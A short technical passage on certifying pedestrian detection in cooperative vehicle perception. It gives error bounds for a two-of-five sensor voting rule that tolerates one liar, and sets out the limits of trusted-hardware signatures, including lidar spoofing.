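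We can state what a certificate would need for the question of whether somebody is on the patch. Suppose the ego vehicle has verified, without relying on the senders' declarations, that five sensors have a clear view. Suppose also that at most one of them lies, that honest sensors miss a pedestrian at most 10% of the time and report one who isn't there at most 0.1% of the time, and that these errors are independent. The ego vehicle accepts a pedestrian as soon as two sensors report one, because a single liar cannot supply both reports. It then overlooks a real pedestrian in at most 0.37% of cases and accepts an invented one in at most 0.4%. Any shared cause of error adds its own probability to these figures.

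Those assumptions are all hard to meet. Verifying a view past the corner of a van takes a map of the van accurate to a few centimetres, so a practical certificate might cover only places in plain view. The limit on liars has to hold for people as well as vehicles, since one person might control several vehicles. The certificate would not cover the patch when B is the only witness.

It would also not identify who lied. Assigning blame would require either a proven limit on how long honest errors can last or trusted hardware. A protected chip in the sensor could sign the raw recording before anybody could alter it, and the receiver could run its own detector on that recording. An insider could then not delete a pedestrian from the data without breaking the signature. But the signature would still be valid if an attacker fired laser pulses at the lidar or used an object built to look different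 from two sides.
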